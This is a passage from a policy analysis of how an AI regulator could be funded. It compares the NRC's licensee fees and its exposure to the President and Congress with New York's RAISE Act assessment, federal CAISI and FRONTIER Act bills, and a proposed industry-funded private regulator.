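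The Food and Drug Administration is a closer match on one point, because drug companies can't choose another federal regulator either. It has relied increasingly on user fees over the past few decades, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes critics' concern that this kind of reliance could shift an agency's incentives. The user-fee programme gives drug companies a bargaining position that nuclear licensees lack. Congress has to renew it every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its goals for reviewing drugs with the companies that pay. The NRC's fee law is permanent, so licensees don't get the regular chance to renegotiate it that Colvin's proposal for annual renewal would have given them.

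### The President's power over the NRC

Fee funding does not protect the NRC from the President either. An executive order of February 2025 required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. Executive Order 14300, issued that May and the source of the fee caps, directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and speed up licensing.

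That month a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, met the NRC's chair and senior staff. He told them to expect to give near-automatic approval to reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had tested, according to three anonymous sources in E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear*. The chair, David Wright, told senators that the NRC would keep its independence. But if the account is accurate, the plan would have weakened one of the NRC's main defences, because developers could have had their designs judged by a department that promotes nuclear power, somewhat as banks can choose their regulator.

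In June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair of the NRC, without giving a reason. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The remaining Democratic commissioners later warned that they could be fired over safety decisions (E&E News, *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*), but one of them, Bradley Crowell, expressed "measured confidence" that the agency would stay on course.

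A year later the Supreme Court removed most of the doubt about the President's power to do this. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from removal at will, because they exercise executive power that belongs to the President. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that independent commissions had relied on.

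The Court ruled only on the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other commissions now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court treated writing binding rules for private companies and deciding cases in-house as executive power, and the NRC does both. The President can therefore probably remove its commissioners without cause.

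An agency's source of income doesn't seem to change this. On the same day, the Court upheld the protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". On that reasoning, an agency funded entirely by industry would have no better claim to independence than one funded by taxes.

The majority also argued that freedom from the President often makes an agency more subservient to Congress. The NRC's experience in 1998 supports this point, since its commissioners had legal protection from the President and still gave ground to a subcommittee chairman. But *Slaughter* leaves Congress's control of the budget unchanged, so the NRC now faces pressure from both the President and Congress. E&E News' *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill* reported that the administration, citing efficiency gains, asked for a cut of roughly 8 percent to the NRC's nuclear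 safety programme for fiscal 2027.

Congress still has some ways to limit a President's control. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a commission to have a minimum number of members, or the support of a supermajority of them, before it acts. On a commission with seats divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority a veto. It could also leave the agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

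## How would industry funding work for an AI regulator?

New York's RAISE Act makes the largest AI developers pay for the office that oversees them. It also requires them to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version in March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

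### The New York assessment

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the charge. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The charge applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. Smaller companies that train such models must also report incidents but do not pay the charge.

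The Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers, divides all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act among the developers "in pro rata shares". The Act has no equivalent of the NRC's hourly service fees, so a developer that reports ten incidents won't necessarily pay more than one that reports none.

The Act doesn't specify what each developer's share should be proportional to. The department could charge every developer the same amount, or base the charge on revenue, computing power or the staff time each company requires. It can choose the method by regulation, but it doesn't appear to have published a formula or a budget yet. The new office, known as DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration on 10 November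 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers are therefore registering without knowing how much they will owe, though an office this new probably won't cost much in its first year. The attorney general is also hiring a separate team to enforce the Act, and the assessment probably doesn't cover that team's costs.

The way the department charges cryptocurrency firms is the best available guide to how it might charge AI developers. Each crypto firm pays an amount that varies with its size, plus an equal share of the remaining cost, as Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* explains. A state law reproduced by Counsel Stack also requires crypto firms to pay for their own examinations. The RAISE Act has no such provision for AI developers.

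The European Union's experience suggests that New York should put its formula in a regulation. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The fees depended partly on how many users each platform had. The European Commission had set out its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions, but the law required a general legal act. The court let the fees stand temporarily while the Commission corrected this. The EU also caps each fee at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI charge built that way would exempt even large developers that were losing money.

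New York's penalty for not paying is also unclear. The office may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean a fine that doubles the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as recovery of the unpaid money, in which case a developer would risk little by paying late. The ban on operating is a stronger threat. But unlike the NRC, New York doesn't license the companies it charges, so it has no licence to revoke and might have to go to court to enforce the ban.

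### Five payers instead of 95

Suppose an AI regulator costs $100 million a year and five developers share the cost equally, so each pays $20 million. If one leaves and the budget stays the same, the other four pay $25 million each, a rise of 25 percent. By comparison, the loss of one reactor out of 95 raises the annual fee for the others by 1.1 percent.

A developer could also leave the pool by merging with another. If two of the five merged, their combined bill would fall from $40 million to $25 million, and each of the other three would pay $5 million more.

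The choice of formula matters more than it does for reactors, because AI developers differ so much in size. The next table shows three ways to divide the same $100 million among five invented companies. The mixed formula, loosely based on the crypto charge, splits half the cost equally and half in proportion to revenue.

| Developer's revenue | Equal shares | Mixed formula | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
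| $50 billion | $20 million | $35 million | $50 million |
| $40 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| $8 billion | $20 million | $14 million | $8 million |
| $1.4 billion | $20 million | $10.7 million | $1.4 million |
| $0.6 billion | $20 million | $10.3 million | $0.6 million |

If companies pay equal fees, the largest pays 0.04 percent of its revenue and the smallest pays 3.3 percent. If fees are proportional to revenue, both pay 0.1 percent, which seems fairer but makes the regulator depend more on its biggest payer. If a company that pays a fraction *s* of the total leaves, the others' bills rise by a fraction *s ÷ (1 − s)*. With proportional fees, the largest company in this example pays half the total, so its departure would double everyone else's bill.

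If an AI regulator had the NRC's budget of $971.5 million and the five companies split it equally, each would pay $194 million, or $243 million if one left. For the largest company, which is roughly OpenAI's size in late 2026, $194 million is about 0.4 percent of revenue. For the smallest, it is 32 percent, which would probably drive the company out of business or at least out of the state. If fees were proportional to revenue, each company would pay just under 1 percent of its revenue, which is $486 million for the largest and $5.8 million for the smallest.

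New York would also have to decide whose revenue to count. Under the Act, affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold that determines whether a company is large enough to pay. If the department also counted it when dividing the cost, Google's share would depend largely on its parent company's advertising revenue. A group with $400 billion in revenue would owe eight times as much as a stand-alone developer with $50 billion, even if their models took the same effort to oversee.

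These sums suggest that the largest developers could easily afford a regulator as big as the NRC, and that the fee itself gives them little reason to fight. As with the 1998 threat to the NRC's budget, a company would gain far more from lenient rules than from a smaller bill. But a developer with $50 billion in revenue could match the regulator's entire $100 million budget by spending 0.2 percent of that revenue on lawyers and lobbyists. Fear of a court fight may have swayed the NRC over Davis-Besse, a reactor whose owner was far smaller than such a developer.

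### Federal bills: who pays and who can cut

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

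CAISI could also charge fees to large frontier developers and to the private auditors it would license to assess them. The fees couldn't exceed its costs, but unlike the NRC, CAISI could spend them without further approval from Congress. If a hostile subcommittee cut CAISI's appropriation, its director could raise fees by rule to make up the difference.

A sunset clause in the draft would have removed some of this protection. The whole section, including the power to charge fees, would have lapsed three years after enactment. AI developers would have had a chance to bargain over their fees even more often than drug companies do.

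In July Obernolte introduced a successor with much less funding, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act. It gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations and would also license auditors and review incident reports. Critics have complained that the bill barely funds this work, and the text supports them. Fees on developers may cover only the cost of registering them, and late payment carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. The bill authorises no other money and gives the office no special hiring powers. Congress could still fund the office through the annual spending bills, but the Under Secretary would have to request nearly the whole budget every year.

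Under this bill, industry would pay for much of the oversight without the money passing through the government. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. The developer could choose its auditor, much as a bank can choose its supervisor. Because so few companies would be large enough to need an auditor, each auditor would depend heavily on keeping its clients.

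The bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules, lets the Under Secretary revoke an auditor's licence, and orders GAO to review the auditors' independence every year. But nothing in it stops a developer from hiring a different auditor next time.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists New York's RAISE Act among these laws. If the bill passed, New York would have few obligations left to administer and therefore little to charge fees for.

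### A FINRA for AI

Several prominent people want a private body to regulate AI. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The idea spread quickly, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Google adopted it in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

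Thomas, a lawyer who proposed such a body in April, provides many of the details missing from these plans. Its board would set the budget, and a federal supervisor would approve it. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and only the board could remove them. He sees this as a way to regain some of the independence that federal commissions lost in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

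One proposal would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A law would set a minimum and a maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing. If American providers sold $200 billion of computing a year, a regulator with a $100 million budget would need 0.05 percent of that, and one with a budget the size of the NRC's would need about 0.5 percent.

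A charge on computing has two advantages over charging developers. It would reach foreign and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) when they run on American infrastructure. It would also spread the cost over many customers, so no single developer could claim to be paying for the regulator. Thomas thinks this would reduce each developer's leverage over the regulator.

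A charge on computing would probably dilute AI developers' leverage over the regulator less than it appears to. The biggest cloud providers are also few and rich, and Google both sells computing and builds frontier models. The charge would have to cover developers' use of their own data centres, or they could avoid it by renting less. It would also fall on hospitals and universities that rent computing for unrelated work. And if payment is compulsory, as it is for the NRC's fees, developers may not have much leverage in the first place.

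The minimum charge could be more valuable because it would put a floor under the regulator's income, a protection the NRC lacked in 1998. But a low floor would offer little protection, because Thomas's supervisor could still refuse to approve any budget above it, and the President would probably control the supervisor.

The proposals divide control over the money like this:

| Regulator | Who pays | Who sets the budget | Who could cut it |
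|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Licensees, and taxpayers for about 16 percent | Congress | Congress |
| New York's office | Large frontier developers | The department, presumably within the state budget | Presumably the governor and legislature |
| CAISI under the June draft | Taxpayers, developers and auditors | Congress for tax money, the director for fees | Congress for tax money, the director for fees |
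| FRONTIER Act office | Taxpayers, apart from registration | Congress | Congress |
| Thomas's private body | Computing providers | Its board, with the supervisor's approval | The supervisor, down to a legal minimum |

### Paying for expertise

Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that price, a $100 million budget would pay for 100 engineers and nothing else. The NRC spends about $347,000 per employee, including buildings and computers.

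Industry fees alone wouldn't let an AI regulator pay high salaries, because a government agency also needs legal permission to do so. The June draft would exempt CAISI from normal civil service pay scales but cap basic pay at the Vice President's salary, which is under $300,000. CAISI therefore couldn't offer basic pay of $1 million, even if its fees covered it.

Thomas's best argument for a private body is that Congress has never given a direct regulator industry funding, faster rulemaking and freedom over pay, though he concedes that in theory it could. The June draft came closer than he suggests. It would have given CAISI fees it could spend freely and some flexibility on pay, but its successor dropped both.

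A private body would also leave the government with a staffing problem, because the government supervisor would need people able to judge the body's rules and tests but would have to hire them on government salaries. Thomas doesn't explain how the supervisor would raise its own budget. If Congress underfunded the supervisor, a well-paid private regulator could have nobody competent to check its work.

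Some engineers would accept less money to work in the public interest, and a regulator also needs lawyers and investigators, who cost less to hire. But evidence from American banks suggests that supervisors who lack money and skilled staff tend to be more lenient. If that holds for AI, paying too little is probably a greater danger than taking the industry's money.

### The case for general taxation

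One argument for taxes is that a charge on developers misses some of the companies that create the risk. New York's law doesn't exempt foreign companies, but the state would struggle to collect from one with no office or assets there. Charging for an open-weight model is harder still, because other people can keep running it whatever happens to its developer. The companies that pay would cover the cost of overseeing competitors that don't, much as NRC licensees once paid for the Agreement States.

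The June draft would have repeated that mistake. It required CAISI to evaluate foreign competitors' AI systems, advise the National Security Council and support American leadership on international standards. It also allowed fees to recover the cost of all the work in that section, so American developers could have paid for the government's study of Chinese models. The NRC's fees now exclude most international work.

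General research raises the same difficulty, because a better method for detecting deception in AI models would help every developer and the public, and no single company should expect to pay for it. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes a new centre that will study whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts its backing at $55 million. The RAISE assessment pays only for administering the Act, so New York is presumably funding the centre separately.

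Supporters of tax funding can also point out that $100 million is a trivial sum for the federal government, and that using taxes would remove any suspicion that the industry had bought its regulator.

The usual argument for industry funding is that developers create the risk and profit from it, so their prices should include the cost of oversight. This is persuasive for work that a particular developer makes necessary, such as reviewing its incident reports, but weaker for research and for evaluating foreign models. Thomas wants the public to pay for testing open-weight models, even though industry would fund the rest of his system.

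Another argument for fees is that annual appropriations are unreliable. Thomas calls them unstable, and the FRONTIER Act is an example of a bill that creates duties without funding them. But fees alone don't solve this, as the NRC found in 1998. They protect a regulator only if it can spend them without annual approval, as CAISI could have done, or if the law guarantees it a minimum level of funding. Either arrangement would make it harder for Congress to underfund the regulator, but would also weaken Congress's control over it.

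Taxpayers and developers could split the cost. Developers would pay for registration, incident reviews and inspections, while taxpayers covered general research and the testing of foreign and open-weight models. The NRC's list of activities excluded from fee recovery already works roughly this way. But Congress might set up the fees and then neglect the public funding, leaving a regulator that could process developers' paperwork but lacked the research to judge whether their models were safe.
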